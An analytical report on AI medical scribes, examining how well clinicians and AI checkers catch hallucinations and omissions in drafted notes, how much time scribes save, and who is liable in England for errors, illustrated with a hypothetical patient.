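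The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes an earlier simulation with 223 health professionals that did make that comparison. Correct AI advice made participants far more likely to decide correctly, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy below baseline. A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, planted errors in advice from a later version of ChatGPT. Physicians who also saw accuracy cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice, so physicians without the cues had presumably let some errors through.

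Doctors do not always follow AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. If the physicians had copied its answers, their scores should have risen. The paper notes that most randomised evidence comes from written cases rather than live consultations. Its own test of an AI that made suggestions during simulated visits found a sign of overreliance.

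An error in a scribe's note should be easier to catch than wrong advice. A diagnosis takes judgement, and a plausible wrong one can persuade a good doctor. Whether Mrs Carter takes ramipril is a matter of fact, and her GP heard the answer. However, the physicians in the Pakistani trial had the whole case on paper and could reread it whenever a recommendation looked odd, while Mrs Carter's GP usually has only a memory of the visit. The catch rate for notes could therefore be higher or lower than in the experiments, which show that trained doctors miss planted errors even when they can check the facts. A trial could measure the rate for notes using actors as patients, so that no false line entered a real record.

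### Physicians overseeing a diagnostic AI

A study by Google researchers came closer to the scribe's situation by having doctors review complete AI-written notes. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios and typed their answers to AMIE's questions. AMIE took the history but was instructed not to give medical advice. It then wrote a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient.

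An experienced primary care physician reviewed each case on a screen that showed the full transcript beside the note. The physician could edit any part of the note and the drafted message, then either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career doctors handled the same scenarios under the same rules, and the reviewing physicians did not know who had written each note. Independent physicians then rated both the original and the edited notes.

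Across all the groups, the overseers thought that 40% of the sections they reviewed needed a clinically significant change. Yet the raters found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care from the edits, either in the proposed diagnoses or in the plans. The edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened them in 13. The raters endorsed only half of the overseers' final decisions on AMIE's cases, and their main complaint was that the overseers had not edited the notes appropriately.

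The reviews may still have been useful. AMIE's proposals were already good, which left less to improve. Its top diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of the scenarios according to an automated check, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors. Many of the edits cut text, including AMIE's justification for its diagnosis, and raters may have valued text that the overseers considered clutter. Vedadi and colleagues also suspect a problem with the rating scales, since earlier work had found that raters agree much less about notes when a scribe is involved. They add that overseers and raters may have had different readers in mind, such as the patient, the next doctor or a billing department.

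The same study contains the best evidence that doctors correct hallucinations. Vedadi and colleagues call these confabulations and found them at similar rates in AMIE's notes (12.5%) and in the human ones (14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 21% for the early-career doctors, whose errors they describe as misremembering). From a qualitative reading of the cases, they report that the overseers were "consistently able to correct these confabulations", but they do not count how many the overseers missed. The finding is still plausible, and it fits with the lack of overall improvement, because an overseer could remove an invented symptom and still shorten a useful explanation or change a correct diagnosis to a worse one.

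The conditions favoured the overseers because the consultation took place in writing. The transcript contained everything the patient had communicated, so an overseer who doubted a symptom could look it up in seconds. A scribe's transcript can be incomplete. Mrs Carter's GP does have one advantage over the overseers, who had never met the patient and knew only what the patient had typed.

One error would have been hard to spot without the transcript, because the reasoning in the note was sensible apart from a false premise. AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then treated its supposed absence as a reason to think an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. The researchers list this as a confabulation, but it began with an omission.

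### Evidence from practice

Doctors also seem to notice invented content in ordinary care. Physicians in the Davis pilot had no planted errors to put them on their guard, yet they found hallucinations in 41 of the 356 drafts and rated nine of these as serious. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told Medical Economics (*AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds*, 2026) that some physicians there had tried a scribe, caught errors and decided that they could not trust it. These doctors clearly read the drafts, but those who still use scribes may therefore be the more trusting ones.

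*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that checked whether doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. Some doctors saw patients who had first used the chatbot, called PreA, and others saw patients who had not. If the doctors had adopted the chatbot's assessments wholesale, a classification program should have been able to tell the two sets of clinical notes apart. It did little better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly in their histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

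The researchers take this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, which many people fear from automation bias, but weaker evidence about whether doctors catch errors. Accepting a correct assessment would leave no trace if the doctor would have reached the same view alone, and a few wrongly accepted assessments might not show up in an average across many notes. The doctors also wrote these notes themselves, whereas a scribe's user starts from a finished text and has to decide what to remove.

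The evidence from practice and the Google study are both reassuring about hallucinations, and the mammogram experiment does not justify concluding that doctors miss most invented lines in their own notes. None of these studies is as reassuring about omissions.

### Why errors get through

**Omissions.** Mrs Carter's GP can catch the ramipril error by reading the line and realising that it conflicts with something she said. To catch the missing cough, the GP has to remember it without a reminder on the screen, and people generally find it easier to recognise a thing than to recall it. *Cognitive reshaping* adds that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check independently, and omissions are hard to check.

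Writing the note used to help with this. Wachter told Medical Economics that while typing a note he would remember, mid-sentence, what he had not asked, and he thinks writing is probably "more cognitively active than reading over a draft". That is one doctor's impression, but a GP does have to recall that the patient stopped ramipril in order to type "BP: stopped ramipril", and can read a tidy paragraph about a knee without recalling anything.

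Doctors do recall some omissions. In the Davis pilot they reported 64 omissions and 41 hallucinations, and rated 7 of the omissions and 9 of the hallucinations as serious. Omissions may be less dangerous on average, but the figures may also lack the worst ones, because a physician who had forgotten an important remark could not report its omission. None of these studies compared how often clinicians catch each type of error.

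**Delay.** Doctors may review notes hours after the visit, when they remember less of it. In the pilot, the median time between the end of the recording and the start of the quality survey was 3.9 hours, and for a quarter of the drafts it was more than 21 hours. A doctor who sees 20 patients in an eight-hour day would see about ten others in 3.9 hours. However, the physicians may have signed the notes before they took the survey, and the researchers thought that same-day assessment limited the problem.

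The evidence that doctors forget is anecdotal. Medical Economics reports that the University of Edinburgh review of scribes found accounts of clinicians who did not recognise their own AI-written notes or did not remember the patient at the next visit. No study described here tested whether doctors catch more errors when they review a note immediately than when they wait until evening, though the experiment would be fairly simple.

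**Time.** Elsayed argues that when a draft looks "good enough", a clinician under time pressure reviews it less thoroughly, and more transcription errors stay in the record. Her paper synthesises earlier literature and has no new data on this point. The argument is plausible, but lack of time cannot be the whole explanation. Flawed advice lowered the Pakistani physicians' scores even though they had 75 minutes for six cases. That is more than 12 minutes per case, longer than many GPs have for a whole appointment. Extra time might still help.

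A long run of good notes may weaken clinicians' review more than a shortage of time does. Wachter asked whether he would be fully attentive to the 50th note if the previous 49 had been perfect, and answered, "If I'm human, the answer is no." He also said that UCSF has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it.

His example looks worse than he suggested once the odds are calculated. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error and the errors fall at random, the chance of 49 drafts in a row without one is only about 7%. But a doctor who catches half of the serious errors will notice none in 49 drafts about 27% of the time, because the notes with missed errors look like good ones. Doctors who notice fewer errors will therefore think the scribe is more reliable and see less reason to check. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions to create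 much the same impression of reliability, but it had no comparison group without them, so it cannot show how much they contributed.

Wachter found it hard to imagine losing the ability to read a note and tell whether it was accurate. He is probably right, but a doctor can keep that ability and still not use it after reviewing dozens of notes.

**Fluent text.** Many people suspect that doctors trust AI drafts because the drafts read well. A scribe that mishears a drug still produces a grammatical sentence under the right heading, while a tired doctor's wrong entry may look hurried. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but says that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. The mammogram experiment suggests that automation bias does not require fluent text, since the radiologists followed a category presented without any prose. Fluent text could still make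 the bias stronger. Testing this would require giving doctors the same error in polished and clumsy wording and comparing how often they caught it.

However, clinicians kept changing "likely" to "possibly", a small sign that polished, confident prose had not made every reader less careful.

### About one serious error a day

The Davis figures allow a rough estimate of how often a doctor has to catch a serious error, meaning one that could cause serious harm if it stayed in the note. If 5.3% of drafts contain such an error, a doctor who uses a scribe for 20 patients a day would receive about one of these drafts a day, or about 21 in 400 drafts over 20 working days.

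The number of errors that remain in signed notes depends on the catch rate, the share of these drafts in which the doctor finds and corrects the error before signing. The catch rates in this table are assumptions.

| Assumed catch rate | Notes with a serious error left per month, one doctor | The same for 100 doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (signs unread) | 21 | 2,120 |
| 25% | 16 | 1,590 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,060 |
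| 75% | 5 | 530 |
| 90% | 2 | 212 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 21 |

A doctor who catches nine out of ten errors is a careful reader by most standards, but still signs about two seriously wrong notes a month and would rarely learn of them. A hospital group with 100 such doctors would have more than 200 of these notes a month, enough for an audit to find if the recordings still existed.

The starting rate of 5.3% is also uncertain because it rests on 19 of 356 drafts. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 3.4% to 8.2%, or between 0.7 and 1.6 drafts a day. The real uncertainty is wider because the drafts came from only 31 physicians, who may differ in how they speak, what they treat and how strictly they rate errors. The drafts are also from 2024, and newer products may make fewer serious errors. Fox and colleagues' one-in-three figure from August 2026 can't replace the 5.3% because it covers a different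 set of errors, judged by a different standard.

Errors that the physicians themselves missed would raise the estimate instead. If they noticed only three-quarters of the serious errors when they filled in the survey, the true rate would be about 7.1%, or 28 drafts a month instead of 21. A doctor who catches 75% of them would then leave about seven in the record instead of five.

These are counts of wrong notes, not injured patients. As in Mrs Carter's case, a pharmacist, a colleague or the patient may notice a wrong line after sign-off, and some errors cause no harm because no one acts on them.

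A single average catch rate also hides differences between types of error. The 19 drafts contained 23 serious errors: nine hallucinations, five accidental inclusions, seven omissions and two instances of bias. The Google study suggests that doctors are very good at spotting content that should not be there. Leaving bias aside, if doctors catch 95% of the hallucinations and inclusions but only half of the omissions, a doctor with 400 drafts a month would miss about one invented or misplaced item and four omissions. Omissions would make up a third of the serious errors in the drafts but more than 80% of those left in the signed notes.

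## What improves review, and how much time does it cost?

An AI scribe saves most clinicians about a minute or less per visit, so extra checking has to be quick or it will use up the saving. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) compared clinicians with and without access to a scribe. Access cut time on the electronic record by 13.4 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, or about 40 seconds per patient for a doctor who sees 20 patients in that time.

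Several measures, such as links to the transcript or a second AI that checks the note, might help clinicians catch more errors. Some have done well on related tasks, but none of the studies described here tested whether any of these measures helps clinicians catch more errors in scribe notes.

### Showing where each line came from

A scribe can link each sentence of a draft note to the part of the transcript or recording it is based on, so the clinician can click on a doubtful line and check its source in a few seconds. Rebecca Andrews told TechTarget about a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe wrongly recorded that she was vegetarian. A doctor who had forgotten the remark might not notice the error in the note, but would see it immediately in the linked transcript.

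Links could also help with the ramipril line in Mrs Carter's note. If the line came from her chart, nothing in the recording supports it, and the label "from the record, not discussed today" would give her GP a reason to ask her about it. A link that only opened the old prescription could do harm by making the line look well supported.

The note omits the cough, so there is no link to it. To reveal the omission, the software would have to mark the parts of the conversation that the note leaves out. Much of any consultation is small talk, repetition or reassurance, so the GP would have to look through many marked passages to find the one that mattered.

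The Google study gives some indirect support for links. Its overseers had the full transcript beside the note and consistently corrected invented content. But every overseer had the transcript, so the study can't show how much it helped.

### Singling out drugs and allergies

Software can highlight words with low confidence scores, or it can highlight certain kinds of content every time. Highlighting low-confidence words would probably not help with the ramipril line, because the drug and dose match the chart and so are unlikely to score low. Highlighting every drug and allergy would include that line and cover the largest group of errors that Fox and colleagues confirmed. The short list of content to highlight could also include the patient's name and sex and, for telephone consultations, any examination findings.

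A stricter version requires the clinician to confirm each drug and allergy before sign-off. This would build Elsayed's minimum check into the software, whereas the control the Ontario auditors recommended applies to the whole note. But people get used to clicking "confirm". A question such as "Is she still taking this?" may be harder to answer without thinking.

Correcting a drug in one place may not be enough. In the notes used in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, about a third of the facts (574 of 1,791) appeared more than once. Mrs Carter's GP could delete ramipril from the medication list and leave "continue ramipril" in the plan. To prevent this, the software would have to show every mention of a drug when the clinician changes one.

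The trial of accuracy cues is the closest thing to a test of highlighting. The cues improved physicians' scores, but the physicians were diagnosing written cases, not checking notes. Highlights might also encourage clinicians to skim the rest of a note, so a fair test would include the errors they catch in unhighlighted text.

### Reviewing the note with the patient

If the GP reviews the draft before Mrs Carter leaves, the conversation is fresh and the GP can ask her about anything doubtful. But scribes tend to shift work on the note to after the visit. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026) filmed nine Ontario physicians in simulated visits, half of which used a scribe. Without a scribe, the physicians typed for an average of 194 seconds while the patient was talking and spent 155 seconds on the note afterwards.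 With a scribe, they did not type during the visit but spent 209 seconds on the note afterwards.

The GP could review the note during the visit by reading a short summary aloud to Mrs Carter. She would hear "you take ramipril 5 mg once a day" and say that she had stopped taking it. This is the only measure here that still works if the microphone missed her remark, because she knows what she said. It also gives her a chance to mention the cough, especially if the GP asks whether anything is missing.

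Reading aloud has limits. A GP may not want to read out a suspicion of cancer before any tests, or a comment about a relative who is sitting in the room. Some patients won't correct a doctor. Interpreted visits take longer, and the interpreter could repeat the original mistake.

Patients seem able to follow AI-written notes. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports interviews with 20 patients at UW Health, a Wisconsin health system, whose clinicians used a scribe. The patients described the notes as more readable and thorough. But the researchers had invited 856 people, so those who took part may have been unusually interested. The interviews also did not test whether patients could find errors.

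The UW Health team also recorded how often practitioners finished a note before seeing the next patient. Any hospital with time stamps in its record system could do the same. This would show how promptly notes were reviewed, but not how carefully.

### What AI checkers can and cannot find

A hospital could have a second AI model, which researchers call an LLM judge, check every draft note against its transcript and report problems before the clinician opens the note. LLM judges are good at checking what a note contains. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays.

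In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the same researchers tested whether judges notice what a note leaves out. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with an accurate note and a copy containing one planted error. They removed a fact from 298 copies and added or altered something in the other 202. They could not use the clinician-written notes published with the recordings, because their audit found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in each of the 98.

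The researchers tried eight versions of a judge. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether anything important was missing. They also differed in whether they gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score, and in whether the researchers asked the judge once or eight times.

One measure was how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the accurate one, with ties counting as half, so guessing at random would get 50%. The judges got 79% to 94% on added or altered content and 50% to 63% on omissions. The checker used by the researchers' own company, Composo, did no better, with 89% on added or altered content and 52% on omissions.

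In a clinic there is no accurate version of the note to compare with, so the checker has to decide from one note. The table shows how often each type of checker flagged notes with an omission and how often it flagged accurate notes.

| Checker | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Accurate notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge asked about completeness, yes or no | 40–42% | 32% |
| Best judge that gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
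| Software that lists the facts, then checks each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long prompt with the same steps | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Omissions are harder to catch because the draft has no line to check against the transcript. When the draft says "ramipril 5 mg once daily", a checker can search the transcript, find "I stopped it a month ago" and report the conflict. But the draft doesn't mention Mrs Carter's cough, so the checker would have to pick it out of everything she said, decide that it belongs in the note and check whether the draft includes it.

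Deciding which details to include is itself difficult. Two AI models that graded the importance of the same details agreed little better than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models, given a written grading guide, reached 0.66.

Changing the instructions did not solve the problem. When the researchers told Composo's checker to report omissions, it flagged 26% of the notes with an omission, up from 13%, but it also flagged 12% of accurate notes. They also used a program that automatically rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that score better, but its gains disappeared on new consultations.

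The two methods in the last rows of the table worked better because they asked many small questions instead of "is anything missing?" The software first lists the clinically important facts from the transcript, without seeing the note. It then drops duplicates and unsupported items, grades the rest by severity, and looks for each one in the note. For Mrs Carter, the list would include "stopped ramipril because of a cough", and the software would report that this is missing from the note. The single prompt costs about a tenth as much per note and finds more omissions, but it raises more false alarms.

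Suppose a scribe writes 100 notes and 15 have an omission, close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found. The software with separate steps would flag about four of those 15 and two of the other 85. The clinician would have only six alerts to check, and most would be correct, but about 11 of the 94 unflagged notes would still have an omission. That is 12%, compared with 15% without the checker. A clinician who skipped the review whenever there were no alerts would be worse off than before.

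The checker has other limits:

- Like the AI judges in the three-scribe test, it finds nothing wrong if the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note.
- It depends on the transcript. If the phone never picked up Mrs Carter's remark, the cough won't be on its list.
- Its settings did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes, so a hospital would have to recalibrate it on its own notes.

The researchers also gave a physician ten notes on which the checker and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician sided with the checker every time, without knowing which verdict was the checker's. But the physician was one of the study's authors, and ten selected disagreements are too few to show much about routine use.

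Doctors may not do much better than these checkers. The paper cites another study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, and missed omissions and factual errors about equally often. A GP may do better with a note, because notes differ from messages and the GP, unlike these physicians, has just had the conversation. If doctors and checkers miss different errors, using both could still catch more than either alone.

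### Audits and training

The best evidence for audits comes from UW Health. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) describes how the team prepared for its trial by regularly checking the diagnosis codes in notes written with the scribe. After a change to a note template, the codes' accuracy fell from 79% to 35%. The team redesigned the template and trained users, and accuracy returned to its earlier level.

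A clinician who reads one note at a time would be unlikely to spot such a pattern. But the audit covered codes, and a wrong code is easier to identify than a symptom left out of the note, such as a cough. The team used an AI model for the audit, and its scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of professional coders.

An auditor needs more notes to detect a smaller effect. About 20 notes from before a change and 20 from after it would usually be enough to detect a fall from 79% to 35%. If the share of drafts with a serious error rose from 5% to 10%, an auditor would need about 435 notes from each period for an 80% chance of detecting it. A small practice that checks ten notes a month could therefore miss a doubling of serious errors.

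During the trial, UW Health also tracked practitioners' use of the scribe and their time spent on notes over rolling two-week periods, because the supplier can update the software without notice. Consultant360, a website for clinicians, reports that the trial found no drift in the software's performance. Time and usage figures can show that a product has suddenly become harder to use, but not that it has started to leave allergies out of notes.

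The team also had 7,966 notes scored for quality, apparently by an AI judge. The average thoroughness score was 4.57, near the top of the scale, but this is weak evidence that the notes left little out, because judges are poor at noticing omissions.

The evidence for training is weaker. The coding problem at UW Health went away after both the template redesign and the training, so the training may have contributed little. In a University of Chicago pilot described in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, volunteers had to attend a one-hour online session led by the supplier's technical staff. A session like that can teach people to use the product, but it is less clear that it teaches them to doubt it. The Pakistani physicians were misled by flawed advice even after 20 hours of training on AI. Hospitals could instead give clinicians drafts with planted errors and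 then show them what they missed, but none of these studies tried that.

### How much time scribes save

The journal NEJM AI published two randomised trials of scribes in 2025. In one, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with physicians who wrote notes as usual (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). It fell by 1.7% with DAX, which could easily be due to chance.

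Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so they probably saved more time on the notes that a scribe wrote. They also reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". The trial took place at one medical centre over a short period, a limit that UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* acknowledges.

The UW Health trial followed 66 practitioners for 24 weeks, with three groups starting to use the scribe at different times. Afshar and Baumann excluded the most extreme 0.5% of observations and found that time in notes fell by 0.34 hours, or about 20 minutes, per eight-hour workday. The drop in work outside normal hours was not statistically significant after a similar correction.

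The JAMA study is much larger but not randomised. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, of whom 1,809 received access to a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. They compared how each group's time changed, which removes the effect of fixed differences between clinicians. But at four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so those who expected to benefit may have been more likely to sign up.

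Clinicians with access spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation, about 10% of the total, but only 13.4 fewer minutes on the record overall. The researchers suggest that some of the saved time went to other tasks, such as checking notes for accuracy or answering patients' messages, but they did not measure this. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

The 13.4-minute saving is an average over everyone given access, including people who hardly used the scribe. Only about 32% used it in at least half of their visits, and they saved 21.3 minutes.

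In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, physicians spent 72.6 fewer seconds on each patient's note when they used a scribe, but they chose which patients to use it for. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reports that time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes among 3,442 physicians who used a scribe, and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among non-users.

| Who | Measured saving | Per visit, at 20 visits a day |
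|---|---|---|
| The 3,442 physicians | 0.2 minutes per note more than non-users | 12 seconds |
| Rotenstein and colleagues, everyone with access | 13.4 minutes per eight scheduled hours | 40 seconds |
| Afshar and Baumann | About 20 minutes per eight-hour workday | 61 seconds |
| Rotenstein and colleagues, frequent users | 21.3 minutes per eight scheduled hours | 64 seconds |
| Emergency physicians | 72.6 seconds per patient | 73 seconds |
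| Rotenstein and colleagues, primary care | 25.0 minutes per eight scheduled hours | 75 seconds |

The figure of 20 visits a day is an assumption. The clinicians in the JAMA study averaged about 20 visits a week, because many academic doctors spend only part of their time in clinic. A doctor with fewer, longer appointments would save more time on each one.

Studies also differ in what they count as documentation. Murray and colleagues report a 69.1% reduction in documentation time, by far the biggest saving among these studies. They counted typing, handwriting and pasting, but not reading the draft. The whole encounter, from greeting the patient to saving the note, took 861 seconds with a scribe and 923 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only nine physicians, the study could have missed a real saving of a minute.

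### Is 40 seconds enough?

If a scribe saves 13 minutes a day over 20 notes, it saves 39 seconds a note. That figure already accounts for the review clinicians do inside the record system, but it may not include checking done in the scribe's own app. Clinicians could therefore spend up to 39 seconds more checking each note before the scribe stopped saving time.

The next table compares the time some extra checks would take with the 13.4 minutes from the JAMA study. The times per note are assumptions, based on reading at 240 words a minute and speaking at 150.

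| Extra check | Time per note | Time per day | Left of the 13.4 minutes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look into each alert from an AI checker | 1 minute, for about one note a day | 1 minute | 12 minutes | Finds a quarter of the notes with omissions in a benchmark |
| Confirm drugs and allergies | 15 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes | Recommended, not tested here |
| Open the source of two doubtful lines | 20 seconds | 7 minutes | 7 minutes | Recommended, not tested here |
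| Read a 60-word summary to the patient and hear the reply | 40 seconds | 13 minutes | None | Recommended, not tested here |
| Read the transcript of a ten-minute visit | 6 minutes | 2 hours | None, and almost two hours of extra work | Recommended in New South Wales, not tested here |

Audits cost the clinician nothing at the time of the visit, but the organisation has to pay someone to do them.

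Confirming the drugs, opening two sources and reading the summary aloud would together take 25 minutes a day. That would use up all the time saved even by the primary care clinicians in the JAMA study, who saved more than the medical and surgical specialists. A practice could read the summary aloud only when a patient's medicines had changed. If that were one visit in four, reading the summary and confirming the drugs would take about eight minutes a day. But Mrs Carter came about her knee, and the draft showed no change to her tablets, so her GP would not have read her the summary. Her only protection would have been the question about whether she still takes ramipril.

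The time also has to be weighed against the errors it prevents. At the rate in the Davis pilot, a doctor with 20 drafts a day receives about one with a serious error. If the doctor spent all 13.4 minutes each day on extra checking and caught 75% of these errors instead of 50%, it would take about 50 minutes of checking over four days to keep one more seriously wrong note out of the record. Many doctors would consider that a good use of their time, but no study has shown that the extra checking would have this effect.

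A scribe can be worth having even if checking its notes takes up all the time it saves, because a doctor may prefer checking notes to typing them in the evening. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported lower task load and exhaustion, although the researchers say larger trials need to confirm this. According to a table in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, exhaustion and disengagement from work also fell significantly in the UW Health trial, but professional fulfilment did not clearly improve.

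When an AI scribe replaces a human one, however, the hospital saves the scribe's wages but some of the scribe's work goes back to the doctor. UW Health reduced the number of practitioners with a remote human scribe from 250 to 35 and cut its remote scribe costs by $4.4 million. In a separate emergency department pilot, physicians spent 4.3 minutes on each adult note with an AI scribe, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human scribe.

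Andrews warned that managers who expect scribes to make doctors more efficient may give doctors more work, leaving less time for review. None of the five health systems in the JAMA study required clinicians to see more patients in return for a scribe, and visits rose by only about 0.5 a week. Adding one 15-minute appointment a day would take more time than scribes saved on average, leaving none of the saved time for checking notes more carefully.

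## Who is responsible for an error that review missed?

In England, a patient harmed by an error in an AI-written note would probably claim against the NHS practice or hospital that treated her, not the scribe's supplier. The clinician who signed the note is professionally accountable for it, but an NHS scheme normally pays the damages. The supplier's share of that cost depends largely on its contract.

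### One missed drug

Three months after the knee appointment, Mrs Carter sees one of her GP's colleagues. Her record lists ramipril 5 mg and her blood pressure is high, so the colleague raises the dose to 10 mg without asking what she takes. Mrs Carter assumes the doctors want her back on the tablets and takes the new dose. Her blood pressure falls too far, and she faints and breaks her wrist.

To win a negligence claim, Mrs Carter must show that someone owed her a duty of care, that they fell below the standard the law expects, and that this probably caused her injury. Doctors owe their patients a duty of care, so the argument would be about the other two points.

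English courts have decided few cases about harm from AI (4 Pump Court, *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026). Lawyers therefore look to a legal statement published in July 2026 by a taskforce chaired by one of England's most senior judges (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*). The statement does not bind the courts, but Mills & Reeve expects it to influence them (*FutureProof*, 2026).

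Doctors are still judged under the *Bolam* and *Bolitho* cases, so a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did and that opinion stands up to logical analysis. A GP who signed the draft without reading it would struggle to meet this test, because every professional body that advises on scribes tells doctors to read the notes.

A GP who read every line and still missed the error has a better defence. They could argue that responsible GPs check drafts from memory, since no guidance requires them to replay the recording. But Mrs Carter told the GP that she had stopped the tablets, and the GP replied. Her lawyer can argue that a competent GP records that, whoever or whatever types the note.

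The GP could argue that the colleague caused the harm by failing to ask. That failure might make the colleague negligent too, but it would not clear the GP, because a correct record would probably have prevented the new prescription.

### The duty a provider cannot delegate

If the GP is an employee, Mrs Carter could sue the practice rather than choose which doctor to sue, because an employer is legally responsible for its staff's negligence at work (vicarious liability). Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* adds that vicarious liability cannot make anyone liable for the AI's own mistakes, because software is not a legal person.

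The practice could also be negligent itself, for example if it had not trained its staff or had ignored complaints about the scribe.

A non-delegable duty goes further. A hospital that hires a contractor remains responsible to the patient for whether the contractor takes care. The taskforce applies this to an NHS trust that uses another company's diagnostic AI, so the trust cannot escape liability by showing that the developer was at fault. NHS England describes the same duty for scribes and for primary care providers, so it would cover Mrs Carter's practice.

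This duty is not a guarantee against errors, so if her GP, the practice and the supplier had all taken reasonable care and the scribe had still made a rare mistake, she might have no claim. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes a version of this problem in which the clinician reasonably relied on AI output that was wrong, and the defence argues that nobody breached a duty.

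The evidence decides who was at fault, and each explanation of Mrs Carter's note needs different records:

| What went wrong | What would show it | Who may be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The GP signed without reading | The log of when the draft was open and what changed | The GP |
| The GP had thirty drafts and no time to check them | Appointment schedules and workload records | The practice |
| The phone was too far away to pick up her remark | The recording | The practice, if it had not trained staff where to put the phone |
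| The transcript contains the remark, but the software left it out of the draft | The transcript and the first draft | The supplier |
| The software copied an old drug from the chart | The import log and settings | The practice or the supplier, depending on who chose the setting |

A practice that follows NHS England's sample wording deletes the recording once the GP has checked the note, and so loses the best evidence that the software, not the GP, left out the remark. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises organisations to record which AI tool and version they were using at any time. These records help, but they do not show what Mrs Carter said.

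### How contracts shift the cost

NHS Resolution thinks claims are "far more likely" to target the NHS organisation than the AI's developer. Its schemes cover negligence in NHS care, including when staff use AI that their employer has not approved. They do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. Clinicians in private practice must arrange their own cover, and Clyde & Co warns that some insurance policies neither explicitly include nor exclude losses involving AI.

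After paying Mrs Carter, the NHS side could try to recover money from the supplier in two ways. It could rely on an indemnity, a promise in the contract to cover such losses. Or, if the supplier is also legally liable for the injury, it could claim a share of the compensation from the supplier under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

Suppose the claim costs £50,000 and a court finds the practice and the supplier equally at fault. These invented figures show the effect of the contract:

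| Contract term | Supplier pays | NHS pays |
|---|---|---|
| None on liability | £25,000 | £25,000 |
| Supplier indemnifies the practice in full | £50,000 | Nothing |
| Supplier's total liability capped at £5,000, including contribution claims | £5,000 | £45,000 |

Mrs Carter receives the same amount each time. The practice has to negotiate these terms before it buys the scribe, when it has little idea how often the notes will be wrong.

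The Medical Protection Society told an Irish consultation that AI providers sometimes limit or exclude responsibility for how their systems perform, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance* (2026). A scribe company may have reason to do this if it builds on another firm's AI model. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* points out that such a company can be left with the loss if the other firm accepts no liability.

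NHS England also tells buyers to settle what happens if they customise the product. If the practice had written a template with no space for side effects, the supplier could argue that the practice was responsible for the missing cough.

### Why product liability may not help

A patient injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 without proving that anyone was careless. The taskforce thinks such a claim is unlikely to work for most professional AI tools, because the Act covers goods and it is unclear whether a program supplied online counts as goods. Clyde & Co suggests that an X-ray machine with built-in AI might qualify but a chatbot might not. An online scribe looks more like the chatbot, whether or not it is a medical device.

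Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) asks the government to apply strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to AI systems. Medical Protection helps doctors with claims, so it would benefit if suppliers paid more of them. The paper's two case studies are hypothetical and involve a drug-dosing tool and an X-ray reader, not a scribe. Medical Protection also admits that claims from the current growth in AI may take years to appear.

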